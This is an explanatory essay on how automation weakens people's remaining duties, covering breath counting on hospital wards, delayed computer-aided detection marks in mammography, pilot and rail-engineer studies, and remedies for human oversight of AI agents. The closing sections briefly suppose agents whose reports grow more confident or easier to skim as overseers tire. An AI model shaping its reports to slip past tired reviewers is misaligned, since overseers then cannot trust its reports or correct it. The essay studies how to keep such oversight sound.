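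In a made-up example, the share of patients whose rate is recorded rises from 30% to 90%, while the share of those entries that are accurate falls from 60% to 40%. The share of all patients with an accurate rate on their chart still doubles, from 18% to 36%. But the share with a wrong one rises from 12% to 54%, and a wrong number is harder for a doctor to recognise than a blank.

Doctors who estimate a patient's breathing rate instead of counting breaths can miss serious illness. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, family doctors recognised fewer than half of the cases of fast breathing when they estimated and 86% when they counted. The doctors chose which patients' breaths to count, and the samples were small, so the true gap could be much narrower.

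An accurate entry helps only if somebody acts on it. *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards*, a randomised trial in South Africa, compared wards using an early warning chart with wards using their usual charts. Despite training, no nurse with the new chart added up a total score. These nurses recorded no response to 121 of the 128 abnormal readings they should have reported. Nurses with the usual charts recorded no response to 91 of 93, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Some nurses may have responded without writing it down, but the trial gives little reason to think that a chart alone gets patients help.

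### Counting breaths while the cuff inflates

*Improving Respiratory Rate Accuracy in the Hospital* (2019) describes a project in which staff on a 28-bed American ward became both faster and more accurate. Care assistants took the vital signs there, and the project team taught them to count breaths during the 30 seconds or so that an automatic cuff needs to measure blood pressure. The team bought three stopwatches at $5 each and spent less than seven hours on meetings and teaching.

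To check accuracy, a trained team member counted a patient's breaths within half an hour of the assistant's measurement. The team did this 100 times before the change and 100 times after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's figure within two breaths of the trained observer's | 36% | 58% |
| Median figure, assistants | 18 | 14 |
| Median figure, trained observers | 12 | 14 |
| Median time for a full set of vital signs | 2 min 36 s | 1 min 55 s |

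This restores something like the old arrangement, in which nurses counted breaths while holding the patient's wrist. The assistant already has to wait beside the patient, so counting breaths no longer takes time from other work.

The hospital's electronic records support the result. After the change, the breathing rates recorded on this ward varied more naturally, while those on two comparison wards changed little. But three of the 11 assistants still entered a narrow range of values, now several breaths lower than before. They may have learned a better number to enter without learning to count breaths.

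The breathing rates that assistants recorded had mostly been too high, so the clearest benefit was fewer false alarms. The share of hospital stays in which a patient met a common threshold for suspected sepsis only because of fast breathing fell by 7.8 percentage points, after adjusting for changes on the comparison wards. The team did not test whether assistants recognised more of the patients who were getting worse, and it followed the records for only two months.

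The project team estimated that an assistant with eight patients would save about 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift with three rounds of measurements, or 11 minutes with two rounds. The hospital could lose this benefit by giving each assistant more patients.

### When to show the marks

Software that marks images could protect a radiologist's own search by not showing its marks at first. Drew and colleagues found that people were no worse at finding unmarked targets when they could ask for the software's opinion. But Du-Crow and colleagues found that people searched less of an image when they knew marks would appear later.

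*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, by the psychologist Melina Kunar, compared three ways of showing the software's marks. Under each condition, students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of those cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 of the images and left the other 20 unmarked. It also put a false mark on a quarter of the healthy images.

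| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | Only if the student asked, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | At once | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Showing the software's marks on request worked poorly because students asked for them on only 34% of the images. They requested marks about as often on images with a cancer as on images without one, so they were not saving the software for the images where it could help. Kunar notes that Hupse and colleagues found marks on request useful to readers in 2013, but cancers were common in that study and some images appeared more than once.

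Showing students the marks after they gave a first answer reduced misses overall, but the improvement came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. Students did not find significantly more of the cancers that had no mark at all, and finding those was the closest task in the experiment to a duty left entirely to the person.

The students reported only whether they thought an image contained a cancer, not where it was, so some of their apparent successes may have come from believing a false mark. But if that explained the whole improvement, delayed marks should also have caused more false alarms on healthy images with a false mark, and they did not.

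Delaying the marks also led students to miss more of the correctly marked cancers (11%, compared with 6% when the marks came at once), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. If the same 5-point increase applied to software that correctly marks 90% of cancers, readers would miss an extra 4.5 of every 100 cancers. To make up for that, they would have to find 4.5 more of the ten cancers that the software gets wrong, an improvement of 45 percentage points. Delaying the marks therefore makes less sense as the software gets better, unless the delay also helps readers find things the software doesn't look for. Kunar's experiments could not test whether it does, because the students had nothing to find except breast cancer.

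### Handing tasks back and passing them on

An employer can also have people do the automated task by hand from time to time. Hancock, citing a 1996 paper by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, writes that people cannot forget about a task once a machine does all of it, because they then have to monitor the machine. People who still do the task regularly may be better at noticing when the machine goes wrong.

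This remedy mainly addresses complacency, and it can make the remaining duties harder. Hancock's pilots, for example, held the flight path less accurately when they did the whole targeting task themselves. Their flying did not change significantly from one manual period to the next, so a few minutes of automation did no visible lasting harm. Hancock also warns of a drawback each time people hand over a task or take it back.

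Returning a task to manual work should harm the remaining duty less, or even improve it, when the manual task helps with that duty. A nurse who takes the pulse by hand again has a reason to stand still beside the patient, which makes counting breaths easier. A programmer who writes code by hand for an afternoon has less time to read security alerts, and the coding doesn't help with reading them.

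Employers can also split a task between the person and the machine. In one of Hancock's examples, an autopilot holds the aircraft's height while the pilot steers left and right, though the pilot still has to check the height. In another split, where Hancock's pilots kept control of the trigger, they responded to the gauges faster but flew less accurately than they did under full automation.

**Giving the duty to somebody else.** Kunar and colleagues found in 2021 that two people who searched the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs who sat together became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while people who searched separately became more willing to report a rare cancer. Every image then needs a second reader, and Kunar doubts that Britain can keep paying for this as more women need screening. Uber did the opposite when it removed the second person from its test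 cars and gave both jobs to the driver.

Another option is to automate the remaining duty as well. A wearable sensor can measure breathing all day, but it must be accurate enough to replace a nurse's count. Gonem and colleagues compared changes in the sensor's readings with changes in the nurses' figures, leaving out pairs in which both changes were small. The changes were in the same direction only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Poor counting by the nurses may partly explain this, but Gonem and colleagues concluded that the sensor needed more development before hospitals used it widely.

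The sensor also created work, because each time its alarm sounded the nurse had to check the patient immediately and take a full set of vital signs. If hospitals fully automated the count, nurses would no longer have to remember to do it, but they would have to supervise another machine, with the usual risk of complacency.

### Three hours of attention training

Training is attractive because it requires no change to the machine or the staffing. *Reducing Major Rule Violations in Commuter Rail Operations* (Elsmore and Parasuraman, 2016) tested it on 24 locomotive engineers in a cab simulator. All of them learned about teamwork in the cab. Half, chosen at random, also received about three hours of training in sustained attention, which covered the limits of attention, the effects of multitasking, and mind-wandering.

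All the engineers then drove an easier and a harder route. They obeyed 71% of the temporary speed limits on the easier route and 32% on the harder one. Their rate of correct responses to emergencies, such as a person on the track, fell from 79% to 64%.

The training had no statistically significant effect on anything that Elsmore and Parasuraman measured. On the easier route, the trained engineers reported 10.5% less workload, did 7.2% better on a memory task and responded correctly to 11.1% more of the emergencies. But each group faced only 36 emergencies on that route, and the published averages fit about 30 correct responses with training and 27 without. A difference of three could easily be luck, especially since the study compared the groups on eight measures and two routes.

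The researchers suggest that training might help on easy routes because errors there come from mind-wandering, whereas on hard routes people have no attention to spare. This explanation fits theories of attention, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment. Earlier studies usually found improvements only after tens of hours or several days of training, and an employer would have to pay for that time without knowing whether the training would work. This experiment is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from even three hours.

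### Remedies for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer's judgement, and they propose many remedies designed to improve supervision of the agent. The last column of the table shows how each remedy might affect the overseer's other duties, based on the theories and experiments on older machines.

| Type of remedy | Example | Likely effect on other duties |
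|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Takes time from them |
| Fewer interruptions | The agent finishes a block of work, then asks for one review | Frees time for them |
| Tests of oversight quality | A manager plants known errors in the agent's work | May draw attention away from them |
| Training | The overseer regularly does the work without AI | Takes time, but may preserve skills they need |
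| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks or share a long watch | Can reserve time for them |
| Job design | The employer drops targets for the amount of output | Removes a reason to neglect them |

Mitchell and colleagues take most of the remedies from earlier research and report no trials of their own. They present two ways of monitoring oversight as new. One tracks whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires.

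Two experiments with agents are relevant to these proposals, though neither measured an unrelated safety duty. Long and colleagues' tool reduced interruptions of this kind, but developers used some of the gain to run another agent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught more silent defects after seeing their first-round results. All of them got this feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

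Friction that works as intended could still harm such a duty. The hypothetical programmer with three agents, for example, has 15 minutes an hour left for security alerts after handling 20 approval requests. If the programmer must also spend half a minute writing down a reason for each approval, that takes ten more minutes and leaves five for the alerts.

Grouping the requests would leave the programmer more time for the alerts. If the same 20 requests arrive in five batches, the programmer still spends 20 minutes reading them but only two and a half minutes switching between tasks, instead of ten. That leaves 22.5 minutes for the alerts. The employer could then require a written reason for the few actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting a database, and the programmer would still have more time than before. The drawback is that an agent may do more misguided work before anyone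 checks it.

Rotation protects a duty more directly if the schedule includes an hour when the programmer reads alerts and no agent can interrupt. During that hour, somebody else must watch the agents, or the agents must wait. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on overseers noticing that their own judgement has slipped. This is an advantage over training people to monitor themselves, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were usually confident about the defects they missed.

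Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the overseers has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data to judge performance. It can also become less useful once people know what managers are measuring. For example, if a company tracks the time spent on each review, reviewers can leave the window open while doing something else. Warnings given when people's attention slips may be harder to game. Cars that monitor the driver have fewer crashes, but that evidence concerns driving, not oversight of agents.

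Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI, so an employer who adds such friction should check whether staff find ways around it.

### Measuring a duty before and after agents arrive

A workplace can measure a remaining duty before it introduces agents, which most hospitals did not do before they bought monitors. The breath-counting project is a good model because it checked a sample of the work directly, looked for the same change in routine records, and compared the ward with others that had not changed.

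At a software company, the duty might be reading security alerts that no agent handles. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the duty and define a correct response, such as reporting a suspicious login within an hour.
2. Before any agents arrive, plant harmless test alerts among the real ones at unpredictable times, and count how many each team reports. Count false reports too, since a team that reports everything would pass every test.
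3. Give agents to half the teams, chosen at random, and make the others wait.
4. Leave out the first few weeks, while people are learning to use the agents, then repeat the test.
5. Subtract the change in the waiting teams from the change in the teams with agents.

Suppose the teams with agents go from reporting 80% of the test alerts to 60%, while the waiting teams stay at 80%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a loss that large, the company would need about 140 test alerts per group in each period. With 20 people per group and one test per person each week, that takes seven weeks before the agents arrive and seven weeks after the learning period. It would actually take somewhat longer, because repeated tests of the same person give less information than tests of different people.

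The tests should be rare. Pilots in simulators became more alert after a first surprise, and a programmer who finds a test alert every day may start looking for more. Comparing the two groups removes part of this problem, since both get the same tests, but frequent tests could still hide neglect that would appear in ordinary work.

The company should also record how many agents each person runs and how much other work each person has, so that it does not mistake the effects of a heavier workload for effects of the agents. It should plant errors in the agents' code as well, to check whether people are making time for the alerts by approving that code without reading it.

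The company could limit the surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about by reporting results only for whole groups and keeping them out of performance reviews. It should also decide in advance how large a loss would lead it to assign fewer agents per person or set aside time for the alerts.
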